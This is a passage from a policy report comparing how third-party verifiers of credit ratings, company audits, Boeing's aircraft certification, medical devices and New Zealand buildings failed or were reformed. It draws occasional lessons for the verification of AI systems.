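The payment system alone cannot explain the collapse, because issuers had been paying for corporate ratings for more than thirty years without a comparable disaster. Moody's also did some things a purely cynical firm would not have done, such as giving extra weight to its most pessimistic scenarios.

But the incentives were partly responsible for the bad models. Moody's had rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities before it introduced a model designed for them in late 2006. It could have afforded to act sooner. Michalek describes his group as desperately short of staff at a time of extraordinary profit margins. An agency paid by issuers had little reason to spend money on research that might lead it to turn business away. Payment by issuers may therefore have done more damage by discouraging agencies from looking for problems than by leading analysts to approve deals they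 knew were bad.

### What reform changed

Congress gave the SEC some authority over the agencies in 2006, but prohibited it from regulating their methods. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office that examines every recognised agency once a year, and required federal regulators to remove ratings from their own rules. Brookings' *Credit rating agencies in the crosshairs* reports that Mary Schapiro, the SEC's chair at the time, admitted regulators had been wrong to assume triple-A securities would stay easy to sell. Issuers still choose and pay their raters, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Act had done little about this conflict of interest.

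Courts had treated credit ratings as opinions that the First Amendment protects. Dodd-Frank tried to make the rating agencies liable, as auditors are, for misleading ratings that issuers quote in their offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. Some asset-backed bonds could not legally go on sale unless the offering documents disclosed their ratings, so the market stalled in July 2010. The SEC suspended the disclosure requirement within days and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

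Senator Al Franken proposed a more direct remedy for ratings shopping. A board would choose which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. The Senate voted for the proposal, 64 to 35, but the final Act told the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC then had to create an assignment system if it judged one necessary or appropriate, using Franken's design unless it found a better one. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never put a system into force.

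Opponents of assignment worried that investors would see an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve. These concerns are reasonable, but the SEC never tested them. Researchers later tested random assignment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and a California proposal would assign AI verifiers. A legislature that wants assignment probably has to require it, since Dodd-Frank left the SEC free not to act.

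Penalties for the old ratings came late, as Scholl complains. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims, and in 2017 Moody's agreed to pay $864 million.

### Company audits and Enron

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling securities to the public to have an independent accountant certify their accounts, and the SEC, created a year later, extended this to annual reports. Congress had considered using government auditors instead. At a hearing in 1933, Senator Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's accountants' society, who audited the auditors, and Carter answered that their conscience did.

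For most of the following seventy years, the accounting profession wrote its own auditing standards and supervised itself. Companies chose and paid their auditors, and increasingly bought other services from them. In 2000 Enron, an energy trading company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting and other work.

Enron used partnerships that it effectively controlled to hide debts and inflate profits. In February 2001 partners at Andersen, its auditor, discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew its accounting was aggressive, but they thought the fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. In November Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, and a month later it went bankrupt.

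Enron accounted for less than 1 percent of Andersen's revenue, which was about $9.3 billion worldwide in 2001. Andersen therefore had far more to lose than to gain, and even a small chance of exposure should have made it careful. But partners' interests can differ from their firm's, and Enron mattered enormously to the partners who served it. When Carl Bass, a technical specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from the account.

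A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen's clients and most of its staff had left. Its collapse left four large accounting firms. Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying another for fear of having even fewer, and notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

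### Inspecting the auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, required the lead partner to change every five years, and gave the choice of auditor to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Companies still pay their auditors, but the board is funded by fees from companies and brokers, so it does not depend on money from the audit firms it inspects.

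| | Mortgage ratings before 2007 | Company audits since 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The issuer or its bank | Independent directors of the company |
| Who pays it? | The issuer | The company |
| What does it check against? | The agency's own methods | Public accounting and auditing standards |
| Who checks the verifier? | Almost nobody | The oversight board, under the SEC |
| Who bears the loss when it is wrong? | Investors | Mostly investors and lenders, though they can sue the auditor |

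The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its staff select audits and read the auditor's working papers. They report a serious deficiency if the auditor did not collect enough evidence to support its opinion, though the company's accounts may still be correct. They found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. Among the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent.

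These alarming rates are a poor measure of whether audits are improving, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky and change their priorities from year to year. A better test compares auditors who face inspection with similar ones who do not. Phillip Lamoreaux made this comparison in 2016 using auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. He could do so because some countries, including China at the time, refused to let the board's inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might fail. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

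Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the results make it likely that inspection improved audits. Audit firms cared about the inspections. KPMG hired former employees of the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, so its staff could revise the files beforehand. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Re-inspection works only if the verifier cannot find out which cases the inspectors will choose.

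The board's legal position has become less secure. In 2010 the Supreme Court left it in place but struck down a rule that protected its members from dismissal, so the SEC can now remove them at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it could not pass by a simple majority. The board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the SEC's request. Accountants have also challenged the board's disciplinary hearings in court, encouraged by a 2024 Supreme Court ruling against the SEC's use of its own judges to impose fines for fraud.

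### Why audits miss deliberate fraud

An auditor cannot check every transaction, so audits rely on samples. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices and the auditor examines 60 at random. If 2 percent of the company's invoices contain honest mistakes, the auditor has about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one. If managers have hidden a fraud in just five invoices, the chance of finding any of those is 3 percent. Auditors improve these odds by concentrating on large and unusual items, but managers know this and can split a false sale into smaller ones.

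Even a well-chosen sample may not expose fraud, because the people committing it can forge the evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years and accepted documents from a trustee without confirming directly with the bank that supposedly held the money. An AI verifier that relied on test records selected by the developer would have the same weakness.

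Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much corporate fraud goes undetected. Andersen's former clients all had to find new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny from investors and the press, so more of their existing frauds should have come to light. By comparing these companies with others, the economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected by anyone.

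Employees often know about a fraud long before an auditor could find it. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of fraud cases, tips exposed 43 percent and external audits only 3 percent, though many of the cases were thefts from a company rather than false accounts. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the directors who choose the auditor to accept anonymous complaints from employees about accounting. Such complaints may do more to expose deliberate fraud than a closer reading of the auditor's files.

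## Aircraft certification at Boeing

Auditors and rating agencies are separate from the companies they check, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do most of the checking. They act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Some form of this arrangement has existed for at least eighty years, during which flying has become very safe. But it also allowed Boeing's 737 MAX to be certified with a flaw that led to two crashes and killed 346 people.

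### From chosen engineers to company-run units

The first designees, private individuals who certify on the government's behalf, date from between the 1920s and the 1940s, according to draft slides on the FAA's website (FAA, 2023). A designee examines drawings and test results and decides whether part of a design meets the FAA's rules. Some were consultants who worked for any client, and others were employees of the manufacturer. The people who know most about a new wing are usually those who designed it, and the FAA cannot employ a specialist in every system of every aircraft.

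Under the older system, the FAA picked each designee, who dealt regularly with an FAA engineer. In 2005, after heavy industry lobbying, the FAA adopted rules that let a manufacturer run its own certification unit. Boeing switched to the new system in 2009. *The Roots of Boeing's 737 Max Crisis* (Kitroeff, Gelles and Nicas, 2019) explains that Boeing now chose the unit's members, although the FAA could veto them. Boeing managers also acted as intermediaries between the members and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency.

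The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It cites a former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems. He said that designees used to expect to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. He may have overstated how strong the old check was, since the FAA seldom removed designees and once took more than three years to act on its concerns about one.

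According to another set of draft slides from the FAA (2023), Boeing's level of delegation rose from 39 percent before it had company-wide delegation to 82 percent under the new rules, while Cessna's fell from 68 to 55 percent.

| | Individual designees | Boeing's unit during the 737 MAX programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The FAA | Boeing, subject to an FAA veto |
| Who pays it? | The manufacturer | Boeing |
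| What does it check against? | The FAA's safety rules | The FAA's safety rules |
| Who checks the verifier? | An FAA engineer in regular contact | An FAA office of about 45 people, mostly through Boeing's managers |
| Who bears the loss when it is wrong? | Passengers and crew, then airlines and the manufacturer | Passengers and crew, then airlines and Boeing |

### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The first version worked only at high speed and moved the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees each time it activated.

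Boeing had a commercial reason not to draw attention to the MCAS software. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if regulators required that training. In June 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. They warned in their notes that calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed to the plan.

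The FAA at first kept final authority over MCAS. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Kitroeff and colleagues report that FAA managers delegated a batch of safety assessments to Boeing, including the one for MCAS, because they thought the issues were low-risk. They had little reason to think otherwise, since Boeing's early review described a system that would activate only in rare, sharp turns at high speed.

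In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a version of MCAS that also worked at low speed, to improve the plane's handling close to a stall. It could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as before, and could do so repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

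Boeing's engineers concluded that the new version of MCAS was no riskier, because they assumed pilots would correct a malfunction within three seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees a second, so a false activation would shift it by 0.8 degrees in three seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic".

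Boeing never sent the FAA an updated safety assessment, and the FAA's rules did not require one. An AI developer could similarly tell a verifier that a model was low-risk, get a light review, and then make the model more capable.

### Who could have noticed

Four Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the ten-second result. Another asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016 one of them questioned the effect of repeated activations, after a test pilot had struggled to keep the aircraft balanced. Boeing made minor adjustments but decided that the problem did not violate any requirement. The House committee found no evidence that any of these concerns reached the FAA, and no rule required the employees to report them.

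An FAA test pilot also learned about the stronger MCAS in briefings in 2016, but his job was to judge how the plane flew, not whether the software was safe. According to Courthouse News, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about changes that the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft were unaware of.

Those engineers were also new to the work. Two specialists with a combined fifty years of experience had left the FAA's Boeing office midway through the programme, frustrated by what they saw as paper-pushing. The FAA replaced them with an engineer who had little background in flight controls and a recruit who had finished a master's degree three years earlier.

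The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS more than twenty times, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had developed the same fault on a flight the day before, and that crew survived because an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut the power to the stabiliser.

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading, and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so. The grounding lasted 20 months.

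### What the investigators found

The inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021). Stricter enforcement of the existing rules would therefore not have been enough.

Aviation authorities from several countries reported in October 2019, after a separate technical review, that the FAA's Boeing office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency, or more than sixty per engineer. The engineers also had their own certification work. The reviewers thought the FAA had not been involved enough to independently assess whether Boeing had handled MCAS properly. They also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees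 acting for the FAA.

The House committee blamed both organisations, accusing Boeing of concealing information and FAA managers of siding with the company against the agency's own experts. In one dispute, FAA engineers wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case fragments of a broken engine cut them. Managers conceded that the design did not meet the agency's guidelines but decided that changing it so late in the programme would be impractical.

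### The 96 percent and the 39 percent

Kitroeff and colleagues report that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work in 2018, the year after the FAA certified the MAX. They attribute the figure, which critics of delegation often cite, to an unnamed FAA official and do not explain what the official counted.

FAA data for 2018 show that four manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. In testimony published by the Department of Transportation, the FAA also put the delegated share of analysis and testing at about 94 percent. The FAA described the delegated work as routine and lower-risk, and said that it sets the standards and makes the final decisions itself.

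The best available figure for the MAX is that the FAA delegated 79 of 91 tasks to Boeing, or 87 percent. Such percentages are a poor measure of risk, because they count a routine check the same as the safety assessment of MCAS. The FAA could have safely delegated 95 percent of the tasks if it had kept the 5 percent most critical to safety.

The other common statistic, that 39 percent of Boeing's delegated staff perceived "undue pressure", comes from an internal Boeing survey of November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee. In the same survey, 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Both figures are shares of those who replied. The committee's summary does not give the number of replies, and one of its lists of findings wrongly implies that the 39 percent applies to all of the roughly 1,500 delegated staff. Employees with a grievance may have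 been more likely to reply, or less likely because they were afraid. The survey is good evidence that some safety staff felt pressure, but weak evidence of how many did.

### The reform law and the door plug

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company-run unit, and it can fine a manufacturer whose supervisors interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. These changes address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but Boeing still proposes and pays the unit's members.

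The law also set up a panel of 24 experts to examine Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA, the panel made 53 recommendations in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had given managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members, but that some remained.

A month earlier, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug to allow a repair but had not recorded opening it, so nobody checked that the bolts were back.

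This was a failure of production, not design, and it suggests that taking powers back from the company is not enough to prevent such failures. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped Boeing from issuing these certificates for the MAX in 2019, so a government inspector issued the one for the Alaska plane. But a final inspection was unlikely to reveal missing bolts behind a cabin wall when the factory's records gave no reason to look there.

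Boeing has since regained its power to issue airworthiness certificates. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authority of Boeing's unit for three years. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reports that its findings on production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new aircraft of both types.

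Having Boeing and the FAA alternate weeks is a sensible way to test a verifier, and more informative than a promise to improve. The result suggests that Boeing's staff were no more lenient than the FAA's at the last stage of production. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing the two, and the test provides little evidence of how Boeing's unit would handle a new design.

### The case for delegation

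American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while operating more than ten million flights a year. In the twenty years before the Lion Air crash, deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent. Most aviation authorities use delegation and gain expertise from it, according to the international reviewers quoted in *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*, a reference article. Calvin Scovel, the inspector general in 2019, called delegation essential but criticised how the FAA oversaw it, according to AIN (2019).

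This record shows that delegation is not reckless in itself. It is weaker evidence in favour of company-run units, because about half of those twenty years came before Boeing had one. Better pilot training, air traffic control and cockpit warning systems also explain much of the record. The figures leave out both MAX crashes because they cover only American airlines.

The FAA argues, on practical grounds, that it could not do the work itself. AP's *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets* (2019) reports that the agency's acting head told senators that year that ending delegation would take 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year. That is about $2.20 for each of the 811 million passengers who boarded domestic flights that year, which is affordable, but finding 10,000 people with the right skills would be much harder. However, the FAA could have caught the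 problem with MCAS without ending delegation, by keeping that one assessment in-house and having someone who could understand it.

### Would an outside certifier have done better?

Two separate faults contributed to the failure. Boeing employees had a conflict of interest because they had to judge their employer's product, and the FAA no longer had enough experienced engineers to recognise which items mattered.

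Boeing's own financial stake in safety complicates the conflict of interest. The crashes cost the company around $20 billion, far more than it could have saved by playing down MCAS. But the people running the programme had deadlines to meet. They kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing gave the chief engineer stock for keeping to the schedule. Like the Andersen partners who kept Enron as a client, they had immediate interests that differed from their company's.

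An outside certifier would reduce this conflict, since Boeing could not transfer the certifier's engineers or block their promotions. If Boeing chose and paid the certifier, though, it could still threaten to take its business elsewhere, as banks did with the rating agencies. Outside engineers might also have been more willing to tell the FAA about the problems with MCAS but less likely to hear of them. Boeing's delegated staff learned about the simulator result and the repeated activations because they worked alongside the people who designed the system. Requiring the manufacturer to disclose test results and design changes would therefore matter even more with an outside certifier.

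An outside certifier would not restore any of the expertise the FAA had lost. The FAA would still have to decide which items to certify itself and judge the certifier's work on the rest. Its managers could also still overrule their own engineers, as they did over the rudder cables. An outside certifier might even worsen the shortage by recruiting the FAA's remaining specialists, since government salaries had already fallen behind the industry's.

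## Medical devices in Europe and the United States

The European Union relies on outside certifiers, called notified bodies, to check medical devices. They are usually private, and a national authority designates them. A company needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell a pacemaker or a breast implant in the EU. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, which can be in any member state, and the certificate lets it sell throughout the EU. Most devices go on sale without approval from a public agency. For the simplest products, such as bandages, the manufacturer itself declares that it meets the rules.

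The arrangement gives national authorities a weak incentive to be strict. The authority that designates a certifier pays to supervise it, but most of the patients a lax certifier would put at risk live in other countries.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a manufacturer in the south of France, hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body in 1997. TÜV reviewed the design documents and audited the factory's quality system, the written procedures meant to make every implant match the approved design. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit in advance. It never tested the gel in the implants or looked through PIP's business records.

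The documents described a medical-grade gel from an approved supplier. PIP filled most of its implants with a much cheaper gel that it made itself from industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before each visit.

An auditor with no knowledge of chemistry might have uncovered the fraud from invoices. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 implants a year with about 300 millilitres of gel in each. It needs about 30,000 litres of gel, so if it has bought only a few thousand litres of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

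There had been at least one public warning. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent PIP a letter listing at least 11 failures in its manufacturing, after an inspector visited the factory. The letter was a reason to look at the factory more closely, although it concerned saline implants and so was not evidence about the silicone gel.

French surgeons eventually noticed that an unusual number of PIP implants were rupturing. In March 2010 the French regulator inspected the factory, found the industrial silicone and stopped sales. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women in about 65 countries had PIP implants, including some 30,000 in France. A British government review in 2012 concluded that the implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence of a higher risk of cancer. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him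 to four years in prison.

### Who was liable

PIP was insolvent by then, so many women sued TÜV. The most important European ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), concerned a German woman who had her implants removed and claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices.

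The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also found that notified bodies are there to protect patients, but that national law governs when a careless one must compensate them.

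DW's *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* (2017) reported that TÜV was not responsible for the implants, but the judgment did not go that far. *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) explains that the court returned the question of liability to national judges. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017.

French courts took longer and disagreed with one another. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned the appeal court's ruling in 2018. In another case, in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women.

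The difference arose partly because a German plaintiff had to show that TÜV had broken a contract or a rule meant to protect her, whereas French law makes people liable for harm they cause through ordinary carelessness. TÜV maintained that it had followed the rules and was itself a victim of the fraud. That was a fair defence under the European rules at the time, but it is also a good reason to change them, because a verifier could follow the established process and still miss a serious danger, as with Boeing.

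### The 2017 regulation and the queue

The EU tightened supervision in 2013 and replaced its device law in 2017 with a regulation that began to apply in May 2021. Experts from the European Commission and other member states must now join the national authority in vetting a notified body. This "joint assessment" includes a visit to the notified body's offices. Every notified body had to apply for designation again.

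Notified bodies must visit the manufacturers of higher-risk devices without warning at least once every five years and test samples during the visit. Under this rule, PIP would have had at least one such visit while it was deceiving TÜV.

More than 50 notified bodies had worked under the old rules, but only about 20 had been designated under the new ones by May 2021. Demand rose at the same time, because devices already on sale needed new certificates and a new classification rule required notified bodies to review most medical software. The EU repeatedly extended its deadlines because the notified bodies could not keep up, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. Many devices with old certificates were originally due to switch to the new rules by May 2024, but a 2023 amendment gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk.

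A temporary shortage of certifiers can leave a large backlog. Suppose 50 certifiers can each process 100 applications a year, and 5,000 applications arrive each year. If stricter accreditation leaves only 20 certifiers, the backlog grows by 3,000 a year. After three years it reaches 9,000, and it stays there even if the number of certifiers returns to 50, because 50 certifiers can only keep pace with new applications.

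*Conformo.ai Launches AI Platform to Help Notified Bodies* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the EU had 51 active notified bodies and more than 15,000 applications waiting. The press release also cites a Commission survey in which 71 percent of notified bodies reported that a product certificate takes more than 13 months. Conformo.ai sells software to speed up reviews, so it has an interest in stressing the delays. The company attributes most of the waiting to rounds of questions between notified bodies and manufacturers, which adding more notified bodies would not necessarily shorten.

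The delays hurt small companies most, and these make up about 90 percent of Europe's medical technology firms. An official evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found that the new rules had improved safety but often imposed disproportionate costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules*. The extensions also weakened safety by keeping devices on the market under certificates issued before the reform. Some of the checks the reform was supposed to introduce were therefore postponed because the new system was so strict.

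### Europe loosens the rules

The Commission had already tried to free up staff by proposing to reassess notified bodies every five years, instead of after the first three years, according to Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time*. In December 2025 it proposed broader changes to the law. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would instead carry out periodic reviews based on risk, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Some software and reusable surgical instruments would move into lower risk classes that need no notified body, according to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025).

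The proposal would also limit unannounced visits, whose value was the main lesson of PIP. Without warning signs, routine audits would happen every two years, and unannounced visits would happen only when safety data justified one or an authority asked for it, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*. PIP's paperwork showed no warning signs, and the implants were already in patients when surgeons noticed the ruptures. Better reporting of faults could give earlier warnings than in 2010, but manufacturers would have more reason to hide faults if they knew that reports led to visits. A few random visits would be an inexpensive safeguard.

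On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position, which supports simplification but insists on keeping safety standards. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee would halve the certification fees small companies pay for devices for children and rare conditions, and let manufacturers make some updates without a full new assessment. The proposal is not yet law. A separate regulation will set binding time limits for notified bodies' assessments from February 2027, and from 2028 notified bodies must publish how long certification takes. Time limits may shorten the queue, but a certifier with too few staff could respond by assessing devices less thoroughly.

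### American third-party review

In the United States, the FDA makes the final decision itself. Most devices that need its review before sale reach the market through a notification called a 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For many lower-risk devices, the manufacturer can hire an accredited private reviewer, who examines the file and sends it to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide.

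The FDA began a pilot of private review in August 1996 and thought the reviewers could handle 1,500 notifications a year. After six months they had received three, according to MD+DI's *FDA's Third-Party Pilot in Need of Submissions* (1997). Congress wrote the programme into law later in 1997, but private reviewers' share of notifications peaked at 9.3 percent in 2008 and had fallen to 2.4 percent by 2020. They submitted 67 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026), or 1.6 percent of the 4,151 total.

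The programme was supposed to save the FDA work, but FDA staff often repeated the reviews. In a 2018 plan, the agency admitted that this had been routine for many types of device and aimed to cut the share of reviews it repeated to 15 percent by late 2021. The best available indicator of repeated reviews is how often the FDA put a file on hold to ask for more information. The FDA's *MDUFA IV Independent Assessment Final Report*, prepared by the consultancy Booz Allen, puts that rate at 57 percent in 2018 and 35 percent in 2020. Between October 2022 and March 2026, the FDA made about one request for every four completed files. Its draft agreement with industry for 2028 to 2032 still lists ending routine re-review as an objective.

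Many of the problems were poor explanations. Booz Allen reports that reviewers could often resolve them with a clarification or justification, without new data. The FDA's plan also notes that agency staff can consult confidential records of other manufacturers' devices, which the law does not let them share with private reviewers. Training cannot remove this disadvantage. In this case the government knew more than its verifiers, while supporters of private AI verification usually assume the opposite.

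Private reviewers also did not recommend refusal in any of the 233 files completed between October 2022 and March 2026. This may be partly because a manufacturer can fix or abandon a weak file before the reviewer sends it to the FDA. But the FDA refused nine of the devices that the reviewers had recommended. If the reviewers' decisions had been final, as a notified body's are, those nine could have gone on sale.

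### Why manufacturers stayed away

In 1997, manufacturers complained that few devices were eligible and that they would be paying for something the FDA did for free. They also doubted the private reviewers' expertise. Cost became less of an obstacle after 2002, when the FDA began charging fees that clients of private reviewers do not pay, but most manufacturers still preferred the agency.

Private review was often slower, too. The pilot's first two reviews took 51 days, including the FDA's part, when comparable reviews inside the agency took a little over 100. But in 2020 private reviews took 185 days on average, above the agency's target of 116 for ordinary notifications. A manufacturer risked paying a reviewer and then waiting while the FDA repeated the work.

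*The 510(k) Third Party Review Program*, a review article, suggests sending some types of device to private reviewers by default, which would give them enough work to recruit and train staff. It also suggests letting reviewers sell regulatory advice through a separate department, because small manufacturers want advice as well as a review. Arthur Andersen sold consulting to Enron while auditing its accounts, which is a reason to be wary of that proposal. The FDA has so far withdrawn one firm's accreditation, in 2021, after the firm misrepresented who had signed off its reviews.

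### Strict accreditation or enough verifiers

| | European notified bodies | American third-party reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, if it wants one |
| Who pays it? | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| What does it check against? | EU safety and performance rules | Equivalence to a device already on sale |
| Who checks the verifier? | National authorities, with joint assessments since 2013 | The FDA, which receives every file |
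| Who bears the loss when it is wrong? | Patients, then the manufacturer and sometimes the notified body | Patients, then the manufacturer |

A shortage of verifiers does much more harm when the law requires manufacturers to use them. In Europe, a device without a notified body's certificate has to wait or leave the market. In the United States, a manufacturer that cannot find a good private reviewer goes to the FDA. The number of accredited bodies is a poor measure of capacity. The FDA recognises nine reviewers, but two of them handled 65 of the 67 notifications in 2025.

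The EU set the date for its new requirements before it knew how many certifiers would qualify. It could have delayed each requirement until enough certifiers had qualified, but manufacturers and certifiers that preferred the old rules would then have had a reason to move slowly. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk systems. Brundage and colleagues consider expanding the supply of AI auditors quickly, without lowering quality, one of the field's most urgent problems.

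The FDA's 2018 plan would let the agency admit new verifiers before it trusts them. The agency would repeat all of a new reviewer's early work. After enough good results, it would check only some files, at increasingly long intervals, and a bad result could bring back full checks. This makes accreditation easier to get but harder to keep. This approach requires a public agency that can do the reviews itself, which the EU mostly lacks for devices.

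Spot checks also reveal little unless there are many files to sample. The busiest American reviewer submitted 41 in 2025. If one in twenty of its reviews were badly flawed and the FDA checked one in ten, the agency would check about four files and have less than a one in five chance of finding a flawed one.

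## Private building certifiers in New Zealand and England

In the 1990s New Zealand adopted something close to a regulatory market for buildings. The law specified how a building had to perform, left the method to the builder, and let private certifiers compete with local councils to check the work. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, and many rotted. England has let developers hire private inspectors since the 1980s, but the inspector responsible for Grenfell Tower, where a fire killed 72 people in 2017, worked for the local council.

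### A code that stated results

Before the Building Act 1991, New Zealand builders followed detailed bylaws that differed between councils, and 19 government departments administered building rules under more than 30 Acts. The 1991 Act replaced these with a single national code, which took effect in January 1993. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, explain that builders could comply by following a published "acceptable solution", a recipe that inspectors had to accept. Builders could instead use other materials and methods if they satisfied the inspector "on reasonable grounds" that the building would perform as the code required.

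The owner could use the council's inspectors or hire a private certifier. A national regulator, the Building Industry Authority, approved the certifiers, and councils had to accept their certificates. The Act did not require any inspections during construction (May 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*). Some certifiers estimated that they did half of the country's inspections before the crisis (Laxon, *New Zealand Herald*).

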